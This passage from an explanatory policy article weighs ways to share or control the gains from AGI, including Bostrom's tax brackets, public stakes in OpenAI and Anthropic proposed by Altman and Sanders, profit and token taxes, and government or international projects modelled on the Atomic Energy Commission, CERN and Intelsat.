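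Another objection came from a reader on LessWrong, a discussion forum. He found it hard to accept a plan that made enormous fortunes legitimate for founders and investors who, in his view, had increased the danger from AI. He had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, so as not to add to that danger. Bostrom replied that society should be slow to take back what people earned under existing rules, but that governments could add higher tax brackets, such as an extra 10% on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion, or above 1% of GDP. At November's offer price, each of Anthropic's founders owned shares worth about $20 billion, so the price would have to rise about fiftyfold before the $1 trillion threshold affected any of them.

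The objection about control is more serious, because shareholders' votes depend on how much stock they own, while the risk of death doesn't depend on wealth. An investor with 1% of a $1 trillion company has as many votes as 10 million people with $1,000 of stock each, if all the shares are of the same class. Bostrom expects stockholders to care about more than profit when a product could change the world. Even so, a rich man of 80 who hopes that AGI will cure his illness might accept a gamble that a young mother without shares would refuse. She would have to rely on the host government to stop it, and she could not vote for that government unless she were American.

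### Altman, Sanders and a public stake

A government can also acquire shares for its citizens, so that they don't need savings to buy them. In 2025 Altman offered the Trump administration part of OpenAI. According to Semafor, he had in mind a cross between the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth, and Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for American children. In April 2026 OpenAI published a version of the idea, called a "Public Wealth Fund".

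Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, went much further in June, calling for the public to own half of the big AI companies. The two met at Altman's request. Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting*, report that Altman supported public ownership in general but would not accept 50%. The percentage mattered to Sanders because he wanted the public to have a say in the companies' decisions as well as an income. His spokesman said Altman had not committed to any of Sanders's main points.

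Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million (Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026)). Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI work. The president would nominate a seven-member commission from a bipartisan list, and the Senate would confirm it. The commission would vote the shares and could try to block decisions that harmed the public. Sanders's office estimates that a 5% annual payment would give every American more than $1,000 (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*).

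OpenAI's own proposal became public in early July. Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to give 5% of its equity to a fund like Alaska's, according to a *Financial Times* report that Tom's Hardware summarizes. A 5% stake in OpenAI was worth about $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from its March funding round.

The next table shows what such stakes would be worth per person, assuming 340 million Americans and 8 billion people in the world. The bottom two rows use Sanders's estimate that a 50% stake in the companies his bill covers is worth $7 trillion.

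| Public stake | Value | Per American | Per person worldwide | Yearly payment per American, at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of one company worth $1 trillion | $50 billion | $150 | $6 | $7 |
| 5% of all the companies | $700 billion | $2,100 | $88 | $100 |
| 50% of all the companies | $7 trillion | $21,000 | $875 | $1,000 |

The $150 is the value of the whole stake, which people could spend only by selling it. A stake of this size would not replace a lost salary unless the company became many times more valuable. If it became 100 times more valuable, the yearly payment would be about $700.

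Even the $1,000 is doubtful. Sanders's fund could not sell its shares, and he told reporters that the money would come from dividends. A 5% payment would require the companies to distribute 5% of their market value to all their stockholders every year. Anthropic, valued at $1.5 trillion, would have to pay out $75 billion a year, more than its annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Semafor that he expects no normal dividends from AI companies for a very long time.

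The bill would also limit the dividend to people in America, even though Sanders argues in his statement that AI is based on "the collective knowledge of humanity". If he is right, most of the people with a claim live in other countries.

### What became of the talks

President Trump liked the idea and said he would gather 12 or 15 executives to discuss it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic, and the government's export controls on Anthropic made any meeting more awkward.

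The White House had released no details as of July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (August 2026), and no agreement has become public since. Anthropic set aside 5% of its stock in October, but for a fund that it owns itself. OpenAI's plan and Sanders's would probably both need an act of Congress, and companies or their stockholders might challenge Sanders's as unconstitutional. Roll Call judged his bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, but Trump could still veto the bill.

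Some observers doubt that the companies' motives were generous. One investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI called the proposal a "political move" to win favor with the administration (Axios, *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. Fortune (2026) said the talks might lead to a huge taxpayer investment in unprofitable startups. If the government paid $50 billion for $50 billion of shares, rather than receiving them as a gift, the public would gain only if the price later rose, and would lose if it fell.

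### When the regulator owns shares

When OpenAI's proposal became public, the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. Axios pointed out that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest in that decision. If a safety delay cut the value of a $1 trillion company by a tenth, a 5% stake would lose $5 billion and a 50% stake would lose $50 billion.

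For the smaller stake, this objection is weaker than it sounds. The federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, so it gains more from a profitable AI company than a 5% stockholder does. But a share price is visible every day, and voters who received a yearly check would notice a fall, though they don't notice a dip in tax revenue.

A 50% owner would have a much larger conflict of interest, but it would also have the votes to insist on caution, as Sanders wants. The commissioners might instead use those votes to protect the dividend. In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) objects that a government owner would have a reason to keep the companies from ever failing. The bill bans the fund from bailing them out, but a later Congress could still vote for a bailout.

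The US government's recent investments offer some evidence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* counts 30 announced investments that involve direct government ownership, worth $26.7 billion. The best known is a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel, announced in August 2025. Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% by July 2026, so taxpayers have done well on paper. However, Fortune (2026) found that the government had dropped the terms that let it reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant to Intel or share in the profits from it. Accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel stock in March 2026, months after the government's investment had raised the price. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage the trust that holds his assets. Some of the other companies the government has invested in are private and file no public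 accounts, so outsiders can't easily check what the public owns.

An independent fund with published holdings and a ban on trading by officials would avoid some of these problems. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defends public stakes and argues critics overlook their "civic dividends". A 5% owner without special rights would still have little say over how a company built AGI.

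### Taxing the gains

A tax would raise money without making the government a stockholder. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, responded to OpenAI's proposal with "JUST. TAX. THEM." Amodei has named taxes on "relevant companies" and a higher capital gains tax as ways to pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers.

Taxing profits has a practical advantage over taking a government stake in a company, because lawmakers don't have to guess which companies will succeed. If OpenAI failed and a company founded in 2028 built AGI, a 5% stake in OpenAI would be worthless, but a profits tax would apply to the new company. Chipmakers and businesses that used AGI to replace their staff may end up with most of the gains, and the tax would apply to them too. The government would also receive cash whether or not a company declared a dividend. Five extra percentage points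 of tax on a $100 billion profit would raise $5 billion that year.

A profits tax raises nothing from a company that reports a loss, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026. Some people therefore suggest taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process and companies bill for. If token prices kept falling by almost 90% a year, a fixed tax on each token would soon exceed its price. A tax of 10 cents on tokens that now sell for a dollar would about equal their price after one year and be about ten times their price after two. A tax set as a percentage of sales would avoid this. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, a 5% tax on sales would raise about $3.4 billion a year, or $10 per American, and customers would probably pay part of it through higher prices.

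Bill Gates proposed a robot tax in 2017, arguing that a robot should be taxed at roughly the same level as the worker it replaced. The tax would slow automation, which would help workers at risk of being replaced but delay lower prices for everyone else. Officials would also have to decide what counts as a robot, since software such as spreadsheets has replaced clerks without facing such a tax.

Lawmakers could turn the Windfall Clause's rising brackets into a tax, which companies would have to pay whether or not they had signed a pledge. But the next legislature could repeal the tax, perhaps after a campaign funded by the companies. Shares in millions of individual accounts would be harder to take back, which is one argument for the "pre-distributive" accounts that Anthropic supports, in which people would own capital before AI changed their jobs.

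A tax also leaves control of AGI unchanged, and Bostrom notes that a company's taxes go mainly to its home country. Other governments can tax the dividends their residents receive and sales within their borders, but Malawi has few stockholders and few customers. For Malawi to get a larger share, Americans would have to choose to send part of the revenue abroad.

### Governments that build AGI themselves

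In a national project, the government would own the technology and hire the people who built it. The United States did this with nuclear energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian commission of five members, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent, and gave it ownership of bomb material and the plants that made it. Private companies could run those plants as contractors but not own them. The law also treated information about nuclear weapons as secret unless the commission released it.

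This settled who was in control and left no private profits to divide. Hospitals and laboratories received radioactive isotopes for treatment and research. The wider commercial benefits came later, because private companies could not own nuclear power stations until Congress changed the law in 1954. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed during the war to continue full cooperation afterwards, but the 1946 Act cut Britain off from technology it had helped to develop. Britain then spent heavily to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. This is Bostrom's main example of why other countries should be wary of depending on an American promise.

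After 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and license it. Critics complained that it was too lenient with an industry it wanted to succeed, and in 1974 Congress split it up and gave safety to a separate regulator. The commission had this conflict of interest without owning shares in the power companies. A government that built AGI would have the same conflict from the start, because the officials who judged whether a system was safe would work for the same president as those who wanted to use it.

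States can misuse AGI in ways that companies can't. They have police, armies and courts, whose staff sometimes refuse orders, and AGI could do the work of those people. Anthropic could say no when the Defense Department wanted fewer limits on its use of Claude, but a national project would have no separate company to refuse. Voters and judges can restrain a democratic government only if they know what it is doing. Only a handful of leaders in Congress knew that the wartime Manhattan Project existed, and Harry Truman didn't learn of it until after he became president.

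Developing AGI jointly would make it harder for any one country to misuse it. The usual model is CERN, the European physics laboratory that built the Large Hadron Collider. Bostrom thinks a "CERN for AGI" could be fairer and more acceptable to the great powers than an American project, but he doubts that it could keep secrets with an international staff or work as fast as a company. It also would not stop others from building AGI unless governments agreed to ban competing projects. Gans proposed a global public project as a remedy for the failure of the careful company, and it would need the same ban. Governments that agreed to one could presumably also agree on strict rules for private companies, so the agreement between governments may matter more than who owns the laboratory.

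The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 created Comsat, a private company with public duties, to run America's part of a worldwide satellite network. Telephone and telegraph companies could buy up to half of the stock, and the public could buy the rest. The president appointed three of the 15 directors, and a federal regulator supervised Comsat's charges. The law directed that the network serve poorer countries as well as rich ones. Several senators filibustered the bill, arguing that it gave private owners a technology taxpayers had paid for.

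Comsat represented the United States in Intelsat, an organization that governments set up in 1964 to own the satellites. Members earned a return on their investment and voted roughly in proportion to how much they had invested and used the network, though one governing body gave each country a single vote. The United States dominated Intelsat at first, but other countries gradually gained power. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival network with other socialist countries. The researchers Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, whom Bostrom cites, have proposed Intelsat as a model for AGI.

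Comsat's stockholders kept its profits, so the public benefited mainly as users of the service. Satellite service spread those benefits widely because a telephone network is worth more to its rich members when it also reaches poor countries. AGI may give its owners no such reason to include Malawi, since a system that can do most work on its own can be valuable to them even if few other people use it.
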